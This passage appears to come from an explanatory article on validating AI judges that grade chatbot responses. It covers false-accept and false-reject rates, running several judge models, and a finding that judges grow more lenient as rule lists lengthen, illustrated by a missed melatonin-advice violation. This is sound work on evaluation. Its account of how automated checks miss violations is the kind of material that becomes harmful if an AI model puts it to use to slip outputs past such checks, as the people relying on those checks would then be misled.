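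Stability checks and chance-corrected agreement measures such as kappa are sensible ways to test a judge, but they aren't enough for sorting. Stable scores can be consistently wrong, and kappa combines false accepts and false rejects in one number. A developer needs the two rates separately to correct a measured accuracy or to estimate how many questions are in the wrong set.

For the third part, Google recommends running at least two different models and watching for changes in how often they agree. This could quickly catch a problem like MagicSchool's upgrade, because a second, unchanged model would still pass the responses. But it won't catch mistakes that the models share, and Kohli's nine judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones.

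Google also suggests giving each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for everything else. Another reason to do this is that a judge's verdict on a rule can change when the rule is part of a longer list, as Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. When the verdicts conflict, the judge is almost always more lenient with the longer list, and conflicts become more common as the list grows.

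In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 called this a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but not when given the full set of rules. Splitting a long rubric into single criteria is therefore more likely to make a judge stricter than more lenient. A developer who splits a rubric should measure a and r again, since the rates may have changed.
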